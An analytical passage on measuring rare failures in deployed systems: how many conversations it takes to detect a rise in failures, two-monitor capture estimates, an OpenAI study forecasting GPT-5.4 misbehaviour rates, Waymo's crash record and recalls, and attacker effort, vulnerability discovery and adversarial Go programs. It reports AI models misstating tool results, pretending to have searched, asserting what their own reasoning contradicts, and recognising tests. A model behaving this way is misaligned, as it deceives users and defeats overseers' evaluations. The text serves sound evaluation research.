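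The number of conversations needed to detect an increase in the failure rate is inversely proportional to the old rate. If the old rate was one failure per billion conversations, detecting a doubling takes about eight billion conversations. That takes eight days for a service with a billion conversations a day and 22 years for a service with a million. If the monitoring system catches only 30% of failures, these times more than triple.

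The system may change again before the test finishes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests that driverless cars may get new software every week. At that pace, a test that takes eight days to detect a change would often miss it.

A failure rate can also rise at an unknown time without an update, for example when users find a new way to use the system. A long clean record before the rise would push the ratio so low that it would take many failures to bring it back up. The usual solution is to reset the ratio to one whenever it falls below one. This version of the test never stops, so it will eventually give a false alarm, and the developer must choose a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare.

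### Estimating what two monitors miss

All of these calculations depend on noticing failures. Suppose two monitors check the same conversations. The first finds 60 failures and the second finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. Together they have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different failures.

If the monitors work independently, the second one's list is a fair sample for testing the first. The first monitor caught 30 of those 50 failures, or 60%, so it presumably caught about 60% of all failures. It found 60, so the total is about

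60 × 50 / 30 = 100

and both monitors missed about 20. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. With counts of this size, the standard error of the total is about eight.

This estimate is too low when the same failures are easy for both monitors to catch. Suppose there are 200 failures, 100 blatant and 100 subtle. The first monitor catches 60% of the blatant ones and the second independently catches 50%, but neither catches any subtle ones. The counts will again be about 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate will still be 100. The monitors have missed 120 failures, while the estimate implies they missed only 20, and this error can't be detected from the counts alone.

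Two language models that learned from similar data may well share such a blind spot. User complaints and an automatic monitor probably share fewer blind spots, though both may miss a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The safest second monitor is a group of experts who read conversations chosen at random, because random selection doesn't favour blatant failures. But, as with checking a forecast, this takes far too much reading when failures are very rare.

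False alarms usually raise the estimate. If ten of the first monitor's 60 flags were mistakes that the second did not share, the corrected estimate would be 50 × 50 / 30, or about 83, instead of 100. Someone therefore has to confirm the flagged failures before calculating the estimate.

### Failure rates in real traffic

OpenAI has compared forecast failure rates with rates measured after release, although for much more common failures than those in the last section. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model, GPT-5, graded these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, GPT-5 also graded the new model's real responses.

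Some of the results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, are below. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
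| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases were within a factor of two to five of the rate in deployment. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

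Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for eight.

The simulation also outperformed tests built from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the tests built from difficult prompts did so in seven, about what would be expected by chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result fits the earlier distinction between operational testing and debug testing. The simulation may have done better partly because models can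 often recognise ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools responded, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after release and registered new forecasts before looking at the results, so the final forecasts were not strictly made before release. They later corrected errors in the methods they compared the simulation with.

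The measured rates also depend on a grader that makes mistakes. They cover only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and they leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files and other companies' products built on the models. The rates for the rarest behaviours are based on few cases, since 0.9 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations is about two responses.

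Rates also varied considerably while the same model was in service. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these periods. A sequential test that compares a new version with last month's rate could therefore raise an alarm even if the new version is no worse. A developer can largely avoid this by randomly assigning users to the old and new versions over the same days.

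Outsiders can attempt a rougher version of the forecast. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. OpenAI notes in a related post that, by the rule of three, a sample of this size can easily miss failures rarer than about three in 100,000 responses.

Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and that their audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A kind that occurs 20 times on average in a sample of that size has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the audit should find any kind more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. It found none for GPT-5.4. At a billion responses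 a day, a new kind of failure below that rate could still occur more than 28,000 times a day.

A simulation of a million conversations would probably also miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. They warn that even this would not find failures that depend on a new model's abilities if nothing in the old conversations triggers those abilities.

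## Minor failures, severe failures and the record of driverless taxis

Severe failures are often too rare to count, so safety managers have long watched minor ones instead. If both have the same causes, a company that prevents the minor ones will prevent the severe ones too. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a good test case because its injury rate and a list of its flaws are both public.

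### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He argued that these accidents have the same causes and that the harm each one does depends largely on luck. On that view, halving the minor injuries should also halve the major ones.

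The severe failure rate is really a sum over types of incident:

m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + mₙsₙ

Here mᵢ is the rate of incidents of type i, and sᵢ is the chance that such an incident is severe. A single ratio works only if sᵢ is about the same for every type, or if the mix of types stays the same.

Suppose a warehouse records 950 cuts a year, one of them severe, and 50 falls from ladders, nine of them severe. If better gloves halve both minor and severe cuts, total injuries fall by almost half, but severe injuries fall only from 10 to 9.5 a year.

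The evidence for a fixed ratio is weak. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), the safety consultant Fred Manuele reported that he could not find Heinrich's original data. In *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Wang found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have higher death rates. If anything, their death rates were slightly lower, although fatal crashes are so rare that this comparison is uncertain.

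In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were running safely. Those rates count injuries such as slips and cuts, and don't measure process hazards such as too much liquid in a distillation tower.

### When a minor failure is a warning

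A minor failure is a useful warning if only luck kept it from being severe. A car that drives into a closed lane makes the same mistake whether or not a worker is standing there, so a fix that stops the harmless entries will also stop the deadly ones. The rate of severe failures from this cause is the rate of such entries multiplied by the chance that someone is in the way.

A gentle bump in traffic is not a warning of this kind, because preventing it would not protect the worker. Some severe failures have no harmless version. The dose calculator's decimal-point fault always produces ten times the right dose, so nobody sees smaller errors first.

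### Waymo's injury rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets, which excludes freeways. It counts every crash in which its car was involved, regardless of fault. One can recover the number of crashes from the published rates and percentages, and calculate 95% confidence intervals from those numbers with the Poisson method that Waymo uses:

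| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |

In Phoenix, its largest market by mileage, Waymo had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles (interval 0.42 to 0.74), compared with 1.95 for human drivers. In an earlier edition of Waymo's figures, to December 2025, the rates were 0.58 and 1.98.

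These figures are also inconsistent with a fixed ratio of minor to severe crashes. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every one that causes serious injury or death, whereas Waymo has 61 (183 injury crashes, three of them severe). If Waymo's injury crashes were as likely to be severe as human drivers', about ten of the 183 would have been severe, and the chance of three or fewer would have been just under 1%.

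The likely reason is that Waymo has reduced intersection crashes much more than front-to-rear crashes, which tend to be less violent. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. In the human benchmark, there are 60 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes at intersections, but only 34 for every 100 front-to-rear injury crashes.

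A count of all collisions would mostly hide this. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

### How fair is the human benchmark?

The benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

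The most important adjustment is for unreported crashes. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, while Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without the adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% estimate is national, and under-reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

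Choosing which human drivers to compare with is harder. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would have fewer crashes, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate. Waymo also lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

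In an insurance study that Waymo said was still under peer review, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Waymo has an interest in the results, but it publishes the crash identifiers and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Its researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed journals. One of these papers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, and none of its 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, and none of the known problems is nearly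 that large.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its three crashes in the worst category involved a serious injury or a death.

CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* puts US road deaths at about 100 a day, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles.

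If none of Waymo's three serious crashes had been fatal, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, no better than the national death rate. With one fatal crash the bound is 1.7, and with three it is 2.9. The true rate may be much lower, but this mileage cannot show it. (The comparison is also crude, because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths per mile, not vehicles in fatal crashes.)

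Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 600 million in early 2028. If its cars' true rate of fatal crashes were 80% below the national figure, the record would by then have about an 84% chance of showing that they were safer on this measure.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of crashes people have, but a simulation of human mistakes cannot reveal deaths from mistakes that only the software makes.

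### The recalls

Under US law, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For Waymo, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive. These are its recalls from December 2025 to November 2026:

| Recall | Flaw | Vehicles | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|
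| December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus still had its stop arm out or its red lights flashing | 3,067 | 12 citations |
| May 2026 | Slowing, but not stopping, for a flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | 1 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 |
| November 2026 | Moving off against a police officer's hand signal | 4,488 | 1 collision |

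The school bus flaw was a regression. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was itself in the way and drove on. Waymo updated the whole fleet by 17 November. Austin's school district had listed 19 illegal passings, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and at least five came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. A year later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had failed.

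The flood recall followed a single event, in which an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall. CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

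In the hand-signal case, a Waymo car stopped for an officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May 2026, six months before the recall. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, according to CNA's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

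### Why cars kept entering closed freeway lanes

Waymo tried at least three times in 2026 to stop its cars from driving into closed freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the first two attempts. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations identified and responded to closures.

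On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

The June fix changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures in advance and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

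The failures returned in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but three more entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days. These details come from press accounts of the recall filing (number 26E086000), including Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

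California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It cited incidents on 5 and 6 November in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 and another tried to pass police cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too.

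According to Tiền Phong, the first eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The published accounts do not explain why the June software missed these closures. The June fix may have worked only for closures that resembled the earlier ones, or a later update may have undone part of it, as happened with the school buses. Waymo attributed the entries to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger until the remedy is ready, but it does not repair the fault.

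An earlier incident may have been a warning of the later failures. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes six Waymo cars that got stuck on a closed road at a freeway on-ramp. One had pulled over in an area blocked by cones, and the others followed, along with some human drivers. The evidence does not show whether the later failures had the same cause.

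### What a "100% defect rate" means

Manufacturers state on the recall form what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. If a factory fits faulty bolts to some of its cars, the figure may be 2%. Waymo reported 100% in its recalls over flooding, freeway construction zones and school buses, because all the cars in each recall had the same fault in their driving system.

That figure does not measure how often the fault causes a failure. From 1 October to 9 November 2026, a fleet of 4,488 cars had 11 known entries into closed lanes. That is about one for every 16,000 days a car was in operation, or one every 45 years per car. This average is rough because not all the cars drove on freeways.

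A shared fault also makes failures cluster. Five of the April entries date from a single day, and all seven May entries date from another. If one Waymo car mishandles a closure, every other Waymo car that passes may well do the same until someone intervenes. But one successful update removes the fault from the whole fleet.

### Why the list is growing

One explanation is that Waymo's cars are driving more. Its May 2025 recall covered 1,212 vehicles, about a quarter of the number in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year while the crash rate per million miles fell. Waymo also began offering freeway rides in 2025, which exposed its cars to closures they had not encountered before.

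But growth does not fully explain the freeway failures. There were 13 known entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Allowing for the larger fleet, the rate per car fell by about 30%, which could easily be due to chance. Both periods include days when Waymo had restricted freeway driving. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June fix made these failures rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or, better still, how many closures they encountered.

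Better detection probably accounts for some of the growth too. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known school bus failure before anyone issued a citation, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after an incident involving one empty car in a flood. A company with a higher threshold for recalls would have issued fewer of them for the same cars. Outsiders are also watching closely. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that in June a CNN analysis found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful.

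But detection cannot explain everything, because Waymo's software release of August 2025 created new failures at school buses. The company's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in the rate of these failures.

The most worrying possibility is that severe failures are becoming more likely. Waymo's two sets of figures offer a way to check this on surface streets. Subtracting the earlier crashes and miles from the later ones gives the record for the first half of 2026. The table leaves out Atlanta because the earlier edition did not include it:

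| | To December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 0 |

Injury crashes became less frequent and airbag crashes more frequent, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Human drivers would have had about 18 crashes with serious injury or death over the 92 million miles. Waymo's count was zero, which is strong evidence that its cars remained much safer than human drivers on these streets, though the count leaves out any crash for which Waymo had not yet obtained the police report. These figures show no sign that severe crashes were becoming more common while the list of recalls grew.

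None of this applies to freeways, where speeds are higher and the most persistent failure occurred. The 11 harmless entries in the autumn provide little reassurance, because even if they had been independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in four entries leads to a collision.

California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closed lanes, all without a failure, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Seven cars passing the same cones on the same night would count as little more than one encounter, because their results would not be independent.

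## Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

The estimate of how many closed lanes Waymo's cars must pass assumes that the cars meet those lanes by chance. Engineers make the same assumption about loads when they test a batch of bearings. They also assume that a bearing behaves on the test rig as it will in a machine, and that one bearing's failure does not make the next more likely. These assumptions are only roughly true of bearings, and they can be badly wrong for a learned system.

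### When people look for the faults

Lorries crossing a bridge do not search for its weakest bolt, but some people who use a chatbot do look for its weak points. Their inputs form a separate part of the operational profile:

P(x) = (1 − a) · U(x) + a · A(x)

Here a is the share of inputs that come from attackers, and U(x) and A(x) are the distributions of ordinary users' and attackers' inputs. Suppose that ordinary users hit a failure region once in a billion conversations, and that one conversation in 100,000 is an attack. Before attackers find the region, it causes about one failure per billion conversations. If they find it and use it in half of their attempts, it causes about 5,000 per billion. The model is the same in both cases, and tests on ordinary conversations would not have revealed the increase.

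*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) compares reliability with security and concludes that a system under attack never has a fixed operational profile. Attackers abandon methods that no longer look promising and invent new ones, so an attack that nobody had imagined can become common.

They therefore proposed measuring exposure by the attackers' effort instead of by time. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, which is poor evidence that it would resist an attack. Effort can include money, working hours and skill. It also covers cases where time means little, such as a bribe to an employee. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

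R(e) = P(E > e)

The probability that the system withstands a given attack effort e replaces the probability of running for a given time without failure. If each hour of attack has a constant 1% chance of success, the system has about a 90% chance of withstanding ten hours and a 37% chance of withstanding 100.

However, the chance of success per hour may not be constant. Attackers usually try their best ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but they also learn about the system as they go, which has the opposite effect. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel, but said that only experiments could settle it. Some systems might also withstand any amount of effort, in which case R(e) levels off above zero.

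A long run without failures is evidence that a bearing is reliable, but for a system under attack it can be a sign of growing risk, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Suppose an attacker is guessing a password from a list of 1,000 and never repeats a guess. Her first guess has a one in 1,000 chance of success. After 900 failures, the next guess has a one in 100 chance. The owner has seen every attack fail, but each failure has made the next guess more likely to succeed, and the attacker could sell what she has learned to someone else.

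Hours of attack by different people may also not be comparable. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that 1,000 one-hour attempts are as good a test as one attempt lasting 1,000 hours, as they would be if attackers were independent and equally able. This equivalence failed for the injury filter in "What patching does to a learned model", where researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did with the same tool. A developer who reports that a model resisted thousands of hours of attack should therefore also report who the attackers were.

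That experiment measured effort as the time contractors needed to find a failure. Converting that into breaches per week also requires knowing how much effort attackers will spend. If attackers spend 1,000 hours a week and a breach takes 100 hours on average, there will be about ten breaches a week. Doubling the required effort halves that number only if attackers do not work harder in response. Littlewood and colleagues preferred to keep the two quantities separate because only resistance to attack is a property of the system.

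They called their proposal tentative and said they were far from being able to put a number on the security of real systems. They suggested starting with systems of modest security, since only those would have enough breaches to study. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed with two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and rewards, reported in *Towards operational measures of computer security*.

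### Does fixing vulnerabilities use them up?

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. If a program has few vulnerabilities, fixing each one should make the next harder to find. But an attacker needs only one, so fixing some will hardly slow the attacker down if the program has very many.

Suppose a program has 10,000 vulnerabilities, each of which would take an average of a million hours of random searching to find. A random search would then find one of them in about 100 hours. If the developers search for 100,000 hours and fix everything they find, they remove about 950 vulnerabilities, and an attacker then needs about 110 hours to find one. Ross Anderson made an argument of this kind, and Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) took it up and tried to test it on real data.

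Rescorla counted the vulnerabilities found in four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) as each one aged. He found no clear fall in the rate of discovery for any of them. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in a program. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a convincing fall. These results do not prove that the rate was constant. FreeBSD had only 39 vulnerabilities in the data, so even a substantial decline could have gone undetected.

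The answer affects whether a finder should report a vulnerability at all. Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the fault, and many owners take months to install the fix. In Rescorla's model, reporting a vulnerability reduces the expected damage only if

p · (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find it, C₁ is the damage while only a few attackers know about it, and C₂ is the damage after publication. If C₁ is a quarter of C₂, p has to be above 80%. When vulnerabilities are so numerous that two people rarely find the same one, p is far lower than that.

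Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, reached a different result with better data on a single system. They examined old versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, to see when each vulnerability first appeared. People had reported 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years, and 87 of these dated from the first version in the study. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the older vulnerabilities, with about 42 still undiscovered.

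This is good evidence that reports declined, but they declined slowly. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the old vulnerabilities to be reported. Ozment acknowledged in a note to an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), that the decline had started later and been slower than he first calculated. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. Both became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily better than old code.

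None of these studies measured how hard people were searching. Ozment and Schechter pointed out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people looked, for how long, or how skilled they were. The number of reports can therefore fall because fewer faults remain or because people lose interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so a count of fixes may partly reflect how many people were making them.

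Firefox's monthly count of security fixes rose about seventeenfold between 2025 and April 2026, mostly because a better tool for finding flaws had become available. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox had 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the flaws in a single evaluation, and Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some of the flaws that AI models found were 15 or 20 years old. The low counts of 2025 did not mean that few vulnerabilities remained.

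Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that the defects are finite and that developers will now be able to find them all. It says that an elite human researcher could have found everything Mythos found, which suggests that stronger models may not reveal entirely new kinds of faults. It also warns that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complicated for people to understand.

The number of flaws in a fixed program is finite, but the developers keep changing Firefox, and what a search finds depends on the searcher. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes, a small fraction of what Mythos found soon afterwards. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all the hidden flaws. The best evidence that the flaws were running out would be repeated searches, with the same model and budget, that found fewer and fewer. Even that would show only that the program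 was running out of flaws that model could find.

The record of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how little one search can prove about how many flaws remain. In May 2026, heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reported that the model Mythos had found one vulnerability. Curl's maintainer wrote that outside researchers using AI were also sending many good reports (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). By the autumn, the project had 22 vulnerabilities to fix in its October release, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). On 5 November, an automated scan by Anthropic reported 45 more possible vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and 44 low, so the remaining faults may be less dangerous than their number suggests.

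Stenberg expected that someone else would have found the 45 flaws if Anthropic had not, because many people now have capable models. That raises p in Rescorla's inequality and strengthens the case for fixing the flaws one finds. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can also keep C₂ small by updating the model for every user at once. It cannot do this for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

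### New opponents for patched Go programs

It is less clear that a learned model has a finite list of faults to work through. In the best-known experiment on this question, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied programs that play the board game Go, mainly KataGo, which is far stronger than any human player. Earlier researchers had trained opponents that reliably beat KataGo by exploiting a type of position it misjudged.

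Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, some of which stopped the attacks that people already knew. They then trained new opponents against each defended program:

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| Extra training on hand-made examples of the difficult positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A new program with a different kind of neural network | 78% |

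Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one. The attacking programs were poor at ordinary Go, and people could beat them fairly easily. So in normal play KataGo almost never met the positions these programs used to beat it, and its record against strong human players would not have revealed the problem.

The attackers had the advantage of practising against a program that did not change, whereas an online service can alter its model or block an account that seems to be probing it. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it should be easier to defend than open-ended conversation. As with the Gemma language models, retesting only the known attacks would have given far too low an estimate of how often a determined attacker succeeds.

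### Ordinary users also adapt

People with no wish to cause harm can also change a failure rate. Suppose a chatbot rejects a wrong drug dose 99% of the time. A user who is sure the dose is right may keep asking until the chatbot agrees. If the answers are independent and the user asks up to five times, the chance that the chatbot agrees is 4.9%, nearly five times the rate per response. The user stops asking once the chatbot agrees, and then acts on that wrong answer.

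Users also share ways of phrasing requests that work well. A phrasing that one user in a million would think of can spread to one user in 1,000 after a popular post recommends it. If that phrasing happens to trigger a fault, the resulting failures rise a thousandfold, even though nobody was looking for the fault.

Trust may have a larger effect. Suppose that a model makes a mistake in one task in 1,000, and that an unchecked mistake does severe harm in 1% of its tasks. It causes ten severe failures per million tasks. The developer halves the mistake rate, and users, trusting the model more, raise the share of dangerous tasks to 10%. Severe failures rise to 50 per million. These numbers are invented, but Waymo made a real change of this kind when it moved onto freeways after a good record on slower roads.

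A developer therefore cannot rely on an average over past use. For attackers, the natural replacement is a measure of effort, together with a description of their skill and access. Bishop's limit on lifetime failures, N/p_fix, still partly holds because it does not depend on how often each fault comes up. But Littlewood and colleagues noted that after the first breach, attackers can cause many more with little effort. If attackers exploit each of 100 vulnerabilities 1,000 times before the developer can repair it, the total is 100,000 breaches instead of 100.

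The other option is to limit the damage from each failure. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla says a single high-severity flaw is therefore usually not enough for an attacker to take over the browser. This protection doesn't require an estimate of how many flaws remain, but it does depend on the sandbox, where the AI models found several flaws.

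### When a system behaves differently in tests

Unlike a bearing, a computer program can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour on purpose, but a language model may acquire something similar from training without anyone intending it.

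Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of ordinary tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

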